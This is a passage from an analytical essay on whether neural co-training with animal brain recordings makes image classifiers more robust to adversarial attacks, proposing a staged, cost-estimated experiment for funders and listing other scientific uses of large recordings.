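The co-training studies have tested weak versions of the idea, which is the best objection to a pessimistic reading. The monkey V1 experiments used a few hundred neurons, mice have coarse vision, and many of the networks were small. If real data beat the controls only slightly under those conditions, cleaner data from later visual areas might widen the gap considerably. The noisy-teacher simulation shows how noise could hide a real effect.

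Shuffled and pixel-based targets reproduce some of the gains from mouse data. Recording more mouse neurons would not obviously help, since the 2019 target already used about 64,000.

Mineault and colleagues also ran a simulation that suggests how much a perfect teacher could contribute. They trained a small network to resist adversarial attacks on MNIST-1D, a dataset of generated one-dimensional signals, and used it as the teacher, a noise-free stand-in for a brain. With the smallest training set, a student that learned from labels alone had 45% accuracy under attack. Matching the teacher's internal similarities raised this to 62%, but adversarial training raised it to 68%. Combining the two improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point.

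Even a one-point gain may be worthwhile, since by their estimate, achieving it through adversarial training alone could take about twice the compute. The simulation may also understate what a brain could add. Its teacher had learned from adversarial images, so it could add little to a student that also trained on them, whereas an animal's robustness might be of a different kind.

Results from a single data volume can't settle this argument. If the weak-data explanation is right, the gap should widen as researchers add neurons, reduce noise or move to later areas. Existing recordings are large enough to test much of this prediction.

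### A staged experiment

A funder could require evidence in stages, each more expensive than the last.

1. **Reuse the mouse recordings.** Willeke and colleagues have already trained models on five nested collections of sessions. Each model could predict responses to the same photographs for the same seven mice, which would show whether better prediction widens the gap. Adding neurons from the other mice would then test the effect of more neurons. The comparison needs a shuffled target, a thresholded pixel target, a target from an untrained network, and a mixture of real and shuffled neurons.
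2. **Vary one factor at a time.** With the total number of presentations fixed, researchers could trade images against repeats. They could test later areas with existing monkey and human data, using a shuffle that preserves each image's category.
3. **Make a small new recording.** The pilot should increase only the factor with the steepest gap, and the team should publish its predicted gain beforehand. The animals should be new ones.
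4. **Scale up if the prediction holds.** By this point, brain data should also improve a network that already has adversarial training, since that is the alternative an engineer would use.

The first stage needs little compute. Training a classifier for every combination of five data volumes, five targets, five regularization weights and ten seeds would produce 1,250 classifiers. At 34 minutes each, the time reported for one of the pixel-trained networks, they would take about 710 hours on one graphics processor, or 11 hours on 64, the allocation mentioned in Stanford's description of Enigma. Strong attacks and larger classifiers would add to the total, but the cost would still be small compared with that of a new recording program.

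The pilot could also choose images that the current model predicts poorly, which may yield more information per hour of recording than showing a fixed set. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a 2026 study by Cowley and colleagues that modeled macaque V4 by alternating between collecting data and training the model. Mineault and colleagues also recommend recording responses to adversarial images, as Guo and colleagues did at single sites in IT.

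Before the last stage, the funder needs to estimate how much money added robustness is worth. As an invented example, suppose an adversarial training run costs $1 million and brain data improve its result by two points. If each point would otherwise require doubling the compute, the same improvement without brain data would cost $4 million, so the recordings save $3 million per run. A $20 million recording program would then pay for itself after seven runs. If the gain were only half a point, the saving would be about $0.4 million per run, and it would take 49 runs. Researchers who promise robustness in a proposal should be able to supply their own figures for this calculation.

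Delaying recordings from the early visual stages has a modest disadvantage, because the same effort will probably record more neurons later. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can image at once doubles every 1.6 years. For electrodes the doubling time is 5.2 years, so delay is less attractive for electrode recordings in macaque V4 and IT.

### Reasons to record that do not depend on robustness

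Large recordings may be worth paying for even if training on shuffled targets improves robustness just as much, because models trained on the recordings can also help study the brain. Wang and colleagues used their model to predict neurons' anatomical types, shapes and connections. The anatomical data came from the MICrONS project, which recorded from a piece of mouse cortex and then mapped its fine structure. The mapping destroys the tissue, so a model is the only way to run further experiments on those neurons. Wang and colleagues also compared the orientation, direction and position preferences of model neurons with those of about 30,000 recorded neurons.

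In Enigma's data, scale most clearly improved the decoding of behavior from neural activity. The 5-million-parameter model's average correlation with eye position, pupil size and running speed rose from 0.59 with 8 sessions to 0.69 with 323, and an 80-million-parameter model reached 0.77. Better decoding could eventually help with brain-computer interfaces, an application Stanford mentions.

The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that models with so many parameters may predict activity very well without giving scientists explanations they can reason with. That is a fair worry, and one for neuroscientists to settle with their own tests. A program that seeks funding to understand the brain or treat its disorders does not have to show that brain data makes classifiers more robust than shuffled targets do.
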